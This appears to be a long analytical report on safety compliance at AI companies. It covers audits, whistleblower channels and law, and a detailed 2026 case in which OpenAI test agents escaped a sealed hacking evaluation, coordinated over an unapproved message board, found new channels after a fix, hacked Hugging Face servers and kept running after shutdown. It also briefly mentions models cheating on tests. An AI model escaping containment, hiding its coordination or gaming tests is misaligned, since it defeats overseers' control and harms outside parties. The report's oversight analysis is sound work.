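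The first reading seems more accurate about the interval, because the argument against three-month testing would have been just as good if the team had finished on time. But staff may learn from the order of events that the company may move a deadline when a team misses it. Anthropic could have reduced this risk by first recording the breach under the old rule, then having people outside the evaluation team decide whether to change the rule.

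Anthropic has since handled at least one deadline better. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap, records that on May 5, 2026 the company moved a security project's deadline from May 15 to September 30. It said other security work mattered more, and it believes it broadly met the new date. A goal due on October 1 went less smoothly. The goal included thoroughly testing Anthropic's arguments that its models behave as intended. On October 19 the company retired the goal, conceding that it had tested these arguments less extensively than planned. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, and the account is candid, but Anthropic described the goal as "retired", which is milder than "missed".

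### Outside checks

Companies could have auditors assess them instead of grading themselves, but few have committed to this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, 0% for involving an internal audit department in AI governance. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. For outside audits, G42 scored highest at 90%, ahead of Anthropic at 75%.

Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, roughly once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The third party does not judge the substance, so it would notice a missing approval or an evaluation that was three days late, but probably not an engineer who ran every required test without much effort. Anthropic added no second list of shortfalls to its change log between October 2024 and May 2026. Under the current policy, its regular Risk Reports are supposed to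 disclose noteworthy departures from the safety measures it has described.

METR's review of one of these reports shows what a substantive check can add. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) examined that section, with access to some non-public material, and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support the claim. This does not mean the risk was high, but a reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures could have approved the report despite this gap in its central argument.

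Anthropic did not yet have to seek outside review of its models at that point. It must do so once a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also demand a review, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

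*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader audits, in which auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, and would see internal records and interview staff. It grades audits on four levels by how much auditors rely on the company's word. At the first level, roughly the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information the company provides. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more internal information and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

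The interviews may be the most valuable part for staff compliance. Suppose three engineers know that a colleague skipped a step. In Yachison's experiment with students, 9% spoke up unprompted and 63% did when asked. At those rates, if each engineer decides independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 25% without an interview and 95% with one. Engineers who have worked together for years would surely protect one another more than the students did, but even a much smaller gain would be worth an afternoon of an auditor's time.

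Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a government-backed body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They warn that auditing could still become a checkbox exercise. Anthropic has said it will place independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and it plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support this.

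California's law may make companies less willing to record their lapses. The state can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic mostly risked embarrassment when it published its four shortfalls in 2024. If a developer published a similar list about a framework the law covers, the list might be used as evidence to fine it. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, so a lapse under its voluntary policy may not count as a violation. Other developers might protect themselves by promising less or looking less hard for lapses. The FAA addressed the same problem with pilots by waiving penalties for inadvertent violations that they report promptly. A regulator could offer AI developers similar terms for late evaluations, though not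 for falsified ones.

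## Reporting a breach inside an AI company, and the law behind it

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI company's staff ran a safety test properly, so a skipped step usually comes to light only if a colleague reports it. In 2024, staff had good reason not to report such breaches. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

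Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on reporting, and California has passed a law that protects some reports.

### One report at Anthropic

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic learns that a colleague skipped a step she thinks was required in a safety evaluation and filed the evaluation as complete. She can first ask about it informally. Anthropic added this route to its noncompliance policy in February 2026 and posted the new version on March 24. An informal inquiry does not count as a report, so she has not accused anyone if the step turns out to have been optional.

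She can report under her own name, for example by email, or anonymously through a hotline provided by an outside company, NAVEX. While the policy was still private, an Anthropic employee wrote online that staff could reach the hotline from a personal device or after leaving the company, and that anyone who filed a report got a random password for logging in later to answer questions.

An Anthropic employee can report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises in its current Responsible Scaling Policy to investigate promptly and to document the report and its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, substantiated or not. It hears at once about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may also tell the public about such a report, but it does not have to.

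In the first published version, from December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff who raise concerns. The February version added more ways to report and the informal inquiry, and aligned the policy with the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy.

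The informal inquiry probably helps most with slips and ambiguous rules, but it has two drawbacks. An engineer who asks whether a step was compulsory, and a week later reports anonymously that someone skipped it, is easy to identify. And if the board's quarterly update covers only formal reports, the number the board sees could fall even as staff raise more problems. Anthropic could avoid the second drawback by including a count of inquiries, without names, in the update.

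### An insider as investigator

The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports, approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, and rules on what the policy means. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held the post in December 2025. If the engineer's colleague skipped a step in an evaluation that supported a release, the officer who looks into it may have approved that release. The special rule for complaints about the officer might not apply, because the engineer's complaint is about her colleague.

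People who questioned the Anthropic employee online also objected to the alternative for staff who did not trust the officer. At the time, those staff could report to Daniela Amodei on the board, who was the company's president and the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei. One critic wanted a director from outside the family. The employee replied that either of them would give a complaint a fair hearing, but agreed to suggest adding another director.

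The current policy meets this objection only partly. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member, but the rule doesn't require that director to be an outsider, and Daniela Amodei sits on the board. There is a reasonable case for having an insider investigate, since an outsider may not be able to tell whether a missing step mattered. But the company could keep the insider and also send every file to a director who doesn't work there.

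The same employee conceded that when only one person could have written a report, little can be done beyond firmly promising not to retaliate. In a small evaluation team, there will often be only one possible author.

AIWI mainly criticized the policy for covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says that other policies, which it has not published, cover illegal acts and other misconduct, and AIWI found the relation between them confusing. AIWI also praised Anthropic for publishing the policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, and for committing to monitor whether it works. For other kinds of concerns, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists an emergency alert system where staff can report harmful uses of its services and a forum where they can suggest safety improvements.

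The hotline's narrow scope matters more now that many of the company's safety plans are non-binding public goals. The hotline is for reporting noncompliance, and abandoning a non-binding goal probably doesn't count.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers a much wider range of concerns, from fraud and harassment to unsafe models. Under this policy, OpenAI also expects staff to report misconduct, while its Preparedness Framework allows employees to raise violations but does not require them to. OpenAI handles a report differently depending on which of two tracks it falls into.

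OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a rule. The reporter normally hears back within 30 days.

For an "AI Safety Concern", the Compliance team instead consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and take no further action, or refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this process, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation".

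OpenAI's reason for handling safety concerns separately from misconduct is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. That is a fair reason not to investigate a colleague for believing that a model is ready, but a poor reason not to investigate a skipped test, because whether the team ran the test is a question of fact. Yet OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern. A report about a skipped step belongs on the misconduct track if the engineer skipped it on purpose, and on the safety-concern track if the engineer forgot. A witness usually can't tell which happened, so the company would have to investigate to find out.

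AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. The policy had grown from 3 pages to 13, and AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI praised the new deadlines without noting that they apply only to misconduct. It also found that the policy still had no way to appeal an outcome and did not clearly explain how independent the Compliance team is from executives.

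OpenAI tells staff they may go to a government body at any time without informing the company. Going to anyone else is riskier, because its policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny, and how it applies such rules became a public dispute.

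### What the companies told a survey

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their reporting systems. Four gave substantive answers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer this part.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | No (published part of it later) | Google's code of conduct | No |
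| Covers breaches of the company's safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers misleading statements about AI to regulators or the public | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, no protection specified |
| Protects reports to outsiders | Broadly | Broadly | Broadly | Only to a regulator |
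| Deadlines for handling reports | None (set some in 2026) | No answer | Yes, up to a final outcome in 90 days | None |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and some are generous. OpenAI answered that it would protect staff who go to journalists or civil society groups in serious cases, then added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Google DeepMind gave the strongest answers on deadlines and said staff could go to regulators if the company missed them. But it relies on internal policies that outsiders can't read, and the public document it pointed to is the code of conduct for all of Google.

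xAI promised least. Its policy covers only violations of law, so an engineer there who reported a breach of xAI's own safety framework would have to hope that the breach was also illegal. Staff could take a report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a regulator, but not to the board. In an earlier round of the survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI explained why the policy was private: it "only applies to xAI employees".

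### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal experts. When Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, four of the six companies on AIWI's list, still had published nothing or only fragments. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

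Koch's group also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how many reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are. No leading AI developer was publishing such figures when AIWI reviewed the field in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR but has not committed to doing so regularly. Boeing publishes the number of requests its ethics line receives and the share it substantiates. Without such figures, nobody outside a company can tell whether staff use its channel at all, though a rising count would still be ambiguous, as the evidence from other industries showed.

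AIWI advises staff with a serious concern to see a lawyer before using any internal channel. It notes that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who reported internally first, but about 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 also began internally. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. However, the groups are different, and a company can hardly punish someone for a report it never heard about. The figures are a good reason to take legal advice, but a weaker reason to think that companies treat internal reports especially badly.

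### What California protects

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, gives different rights to two groups of employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains the difference.

Any employee may report a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. Large developers violate SB 53 if they do not comply with the safety framework that the law makes them publish, or if they make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Failing to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days is also a violation.

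"Covered employees", the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may also report a danger that breaks no law. A court may have to decide whether this definition covers anyone who works on information security or only a specialist safety team. OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous line for such concerns, which AIWI took as a sign that OpenAI counts all its staff as covered.

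The danger has to be specific and substantial, and it has to come from a "catastrophic risk". That means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.
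- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This provision does not protect an engineer who expects 40 deaths, or one who expects thousands from a cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out. People who work with new and uncertain risks can rarely tell whether a danger qualifies, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that the threshold will deter them from speaking up.

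Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with a very large amount of computing power, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who reports through it gets monthly updates. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that officers and directors get a quarterly summary, except those the report accuses. The developer can meet its duty to inform covered employees of their rights by giving them a written notice each year and having them acknowledge it, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, quarterly summaries or yearly notice, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

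An employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause" to believe it, which is a stricter test. The law also doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report. An employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence could therefore follow the procedure, be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under SB 53.

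A company that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the rest of the law. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The main deterrent is a lawsuit, in which a fired employee can win damages and a court order. The employer bears much of the burden of proof. For someone with as much equity at stake as Kokotajlo, the damages could be hundreds of times the fine.

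Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they removed contractors, who often do the red-teaming and safety evaluations at AI companies, from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Ganz and Koch add that outside evaluation organizations lost their protection at the last minute, and that developers can use non-disclosure agreements to keep them from warning anyone. Koch has an interest in the matter because he runs AIWI, and much of the published criticism in this field comes from him and his collaborators, but the omissions can be seen in the law itself.

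### When a broken promise breaks no law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and it describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic violates state law if it breaches the Frontier Compliance Framework, but not if it breaches only the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework.

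Consider the Anthropic engineer again, now deciding whether to go to the state's Attorney General.

| What she has seen | Does it break SB 53? | Would SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its legal framework requires | Yes | Yes, whatever her job |
| It skipped a test that only the voluntary policy requires, and she sees no grave danger | No | No |
| The same, but the model might help someone build a biological weapon | No | Only if she is a covered employee and the danger is large and specific enough |
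| The company publicly claims to have run the test | Probably, if the claim is materially misleading | Yes, whatever her job |

The gap is narrower than the second row suggests, because the compliance framework covers how the company tests its models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. A skipped test would therefore often breach both documents. An engineer who reports one also keeps her legal protection if she sincerely and reasonably thought the test belonged to the compliance framework, even if it belonged to the other document. The last row means that a company cannot safely lie about a breach, although the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

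The gap is widest for promises that restrain the company's leaders. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model when the company has a clear lead, to submit certain Risk Reports to outside reviewers, and to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. Unless the compliance framework repeats these promises, leaders could break any of them without breaking SB 53. An employee who told the Attorney General would be relying on the catastrophic-risk provision for protection, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law. SB 53 would not protect an employee who told a journalist.

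Where the law doesn't protect her, an engineer at Anthropic would still have the company's promise not to retaliate. Its December policy treated internal reports of noncompliance as legally protected, but AIWI could not establish on what legal basis. AIWI also warns that a company policy gives employees no enforceable rights unless it says so explicitly, and that the standard American employment contract lets the employer dismiss people at will. The engineer would therefore depend on the norms of the company whose leaders she is reporting.

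### New York, Washington and Brussels

New York already has a broader rule than California. Its general whistleblower law protects workers who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as well as those who report illegal acts. It also covers contractors and can apply when the harm would fall on a single person. The law would help an engineer in a New York office who reported a dangerous model, but it would help her less if she reported a broken promise and couldn't point to a danger. Most of the leading developers' staff, however, work in California.

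No federal law specifically protects AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It uses the same standard of a "substantial and specific" danger and would also protect reports to the government about national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft called the Great American AI Act also contains a version. But in July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals before passing any of them.

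The White House has meanwhile preferred voluntary promises. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed an accord under which developers agreed, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". A moral obligation gives a dismissed employee no grounds to sue.

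European law protects more people. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 applies to those who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former employees, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. California has no equivalent. In November 2025, the Commission opened a secure tool for reports about AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice also suggests that a company make its whistleblower policy easy for staff to find, for instance on its website.

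The Directive still requires a breach of law, so it probably would not cover a company that broke a purely voluntary promise. It does little for staff who work only in the United States, though Ganz and Koch think some might take their concerns to Europe anyway. In an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies, every respondent had little or no confidence that their government would understand a concern and act on it. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and employees who answer such a survey are probably more worried than those who don't.

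Companies could close most of the gap without waiting for legislators. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote its promise not to retaliate into employment contracts, and applied it to reports about any published safety commitment, an engineer dismissed for such a report could sue for breach of contract even if the commitment itself had no legal force. The clause would cost a company nothing unless it retaliated. AIWI found no such binding language in OpenAI's policy.

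## The Hugging Face incident: warnings that did not stop the tests

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI staff noticed that models under test were doing things they shouldn't. Some of them raised the alarm, but the tests continued until the models had broken into another company. Reporting channels and whistleblower laws exist for a different problem, in which people know about a breach but hesitate to report it.

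That company was Hugging Face, where millions of developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and the test was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents (copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves) ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

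### What staff saw, and when

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert after a server failed, and signs that an intruder controlled it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
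| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of login credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI has not identified the team that noticed the agents in late May, or said whether it told anyone.

The June 27 decision is the hardest to understand. Responders worked out that the agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A plausible explanation is that tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have reassured them, since a hacking test naturally produces traffic that looks like hacking. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept them for another eight days.

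On July 5, staff reacted much more strongly. They opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server software's developer about the flaw. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or realize why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had found it again only eight days earlier. They repaired the server as if it were the whole problem. In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi criticizes OpenAI for fixing that flaw but continuing to train the models that had learned to use the message board. By July 8, agents had found another way to exchange messages and were back on the internet.

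Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned on July 20 that the intruder was probably its own models, and said so publicly a day later. It reported that the research models had been shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found one more copy still running.

### What OpenAI admitted and what it changed

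OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI also conceded in the summary that weaknesses in how staff escalated the early signs contributed to the incident.

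OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably a generous estimate, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Even if it is right, staff had much earlier warnings. The team in May saw trouble about six weeks before the break-in, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Better monitoring would have helped, but it would not have fixed the decisions staff made after being warned.

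OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule for unresolved alarms came out of this incident. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of model behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. It plans to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

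The new rule might have stopped the test on June 27, since responders had established that the alarm was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and staff could have rated that one lower. It also takes effect only after an automated monitor pages someone, whereas people noticed the first signs in May. OpenAI promises only to escalate what employees notice "appropriately", with no deadline.

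### Pressure to release

The New York Times reported in September that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email, months before the incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the Times story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

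The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), summarizes more of the Times story. Employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Outside researchers who had found flaws that let them read staff's internal messages said OpenAI at first dismissed them.

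The Times saw the emails, so employees almost certainly gave a warning. The claim that nothing changed afterward comes from employees who were not authorized to speak. It is unclear how far release pressure explains the incident, because the model that did most of the damage was not for release. However, OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and at the same time it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release. A deadline could easily have made staff reluctant to stop a test, but nobody has shown that it led to the decisions of June 27 or July 7.

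David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and blamed the company's whole approach in an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He wants AI developers to run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

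Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. A company with so few veterans can't rely on people remembering an earlier scare, so it needs written records that the next team will read.

### Rogue agents or management decisions

Some critics think that the usual description of the incident places too little blame on OpenAI's managers. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that the outcome reflects human decisions, because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and they worry that investigators who start by asking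 why the models misbehaved may end up making the company's defense for it.

Nguyen and colleagues list much the same events as OpenAI but describe them more harshly, saying that the signs in May were "ignored" and the June alert was "overridden". "Overridden" is fair, although the on-call staff investigated first. "Ignored" goes further than the evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what the team did about its discovery in May.

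The critics are right that people chose to continue the tests on June 27 and to restart them on July 7, however surprising the models' behavior was. They also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI's ordinary controls clearly could not contain the agents, which got around the repairs within two days. But OpenAI could shut the models down once it decided to, which supports the critics' main point.

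Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's culture alone therefore cannot explain the problem, though the whole industry may share the same deadlines and habits.

There is much less evidence about the people than about the models. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the week from July 7 to July 13, which leaves out all three earlier warnings. Their report does not assess how well OpenAI investigated itself. (One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been METR's technical contact, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.) OpenAI has published extracts of the agents' reasoning as they decided whether to join the attack, but nothing similar from the staff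 who decided to let the test run.

### Does normalization of deviance fit?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers expected the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets to come back undamaged. When hot gas began to erode them, the engineers studied the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. Each safe landing made the next damaged seal look more normal. Then a seal failed during a launch in unusually cold weather, and all seven people on board died.

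In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. She also described schedule pressure that everyone took for granted, and what she called structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work keeps people from seeing the whole picture.

A run of harmless anomalies is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each anomaly had a 26% chance of causing a disaster, ten in a row would still pass safely about 5% of the time, so ten harmless anomalies don't comfortably rule out a risk that high. This calculation also assumes that the next anomaly will be like the last ten, which is probably false for AI models because each new one tends to be more capable than the one before.

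June 27 is the best match for Vaughan's account because staff saw something unexpected, found an explanation and carried on. AI researchers are also used to models cheating on tests. OpenAI calls this a common problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen, so one more model taking a forbidden route may not have seemed alarming.

Normalization in Vaughan's sense fits the other warnings less well. The July 5 responders did not treat the takeover of a server as normal. Normalization also requires a group to see the same anomaly repeatedly, but at OpenAI different people each seem to have seen one part of the problem over about six weeks, which structural secrecy describes better.

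The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the on-call staff had become used to such alerts, OpenAI needs to set limits before a test and not change them partway through. If they lacked some of the relevant information, it needs a shared record of odd behavior that responders must check. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts staff closed that spring without stopping a test, a figure that would help decide between the two.

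### Which of the four tools would have helped

Nobody has shown that any employee knowingly broke a rule, so harsher penalties would have had little to deter. They might have made things worse, depending on which mistake the company punished. If a needless stop does OpenAI 1 unit of harm and a break-in does 1,000, the company should stop a test whenever the chance of a break-in is above about 0.1%. But if an on-call engineer expects 1 unit of blame for a needless stop and only 20 for a break-in, because many people would share the blame, the engineer will stop the test only when the chance is above about 5%. At any risk between those two levels, the engineer will let a test run that the company should want stopped.

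More monitoring would have helped, but alerts on June 27 and July 5 did not keep the tests from continuing.

A hotline would have done little for the two employees who had already reached top executives. They needed a decision from someone who was not responsible for the release date, such as the board's safety committee. OpenAI's process for safety concerns includes checking whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and that check was needed on July 7. But the process has no deadline, and the tests restarted two days after the incident was opened.

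Peer reporting would have helped most if staff had reported on the models rather than on one another. Like the crew of TWA Flight 514, OpenAI's leaders never got a warning that others could have given them, though in OpenAI's case those others worked for the same company. Before restarting, the leaders could have asked every team that used these models whether it had seen anything similar, since people often share things when asked that they would not volunteer.

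In a culture where nobody resents a needless stop, it would have been easier to act on June 27. But that norm is hard to maintain near a launch, and the new pause rule depends on it less. An engineer who stops a test under the rule is following instructions and so has less reason to fear blame. The rule is closer to making the safe action easy than to any of the four tools.

The rule could still lose its effect in the way Vaughan described. If nearly every page is a false alarm, responders will get used to clearing pages within the 30 minutes and may clear a real one just as quickly.

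## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI had published its account of the break-in five weeks earlier. It accused all three of mishandling sensitive information. They denied it and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

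The dismissals were enforcement at a company that had also relied on staff who argued with it in public. On September 11, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it let him say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The day before, Balesni posted that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone.

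### What each side says

On the day of the dismissals, OpenAI said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers replied a week later with a four-page letter. OpenAI answered that they had broken "clear policies" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

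Most of the detail comes from Wall Street Journal reporting, summarized in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In September an article described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI looked for the source, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, one of the two groups it had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the security team found that the chats with him had disappearing messages turned on.

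The three deny being the source of the article and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each has also described what OpenAI told them. The table draws on ABC News, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and a piece Koch wrote with two other critics of OpenAI.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
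|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job |
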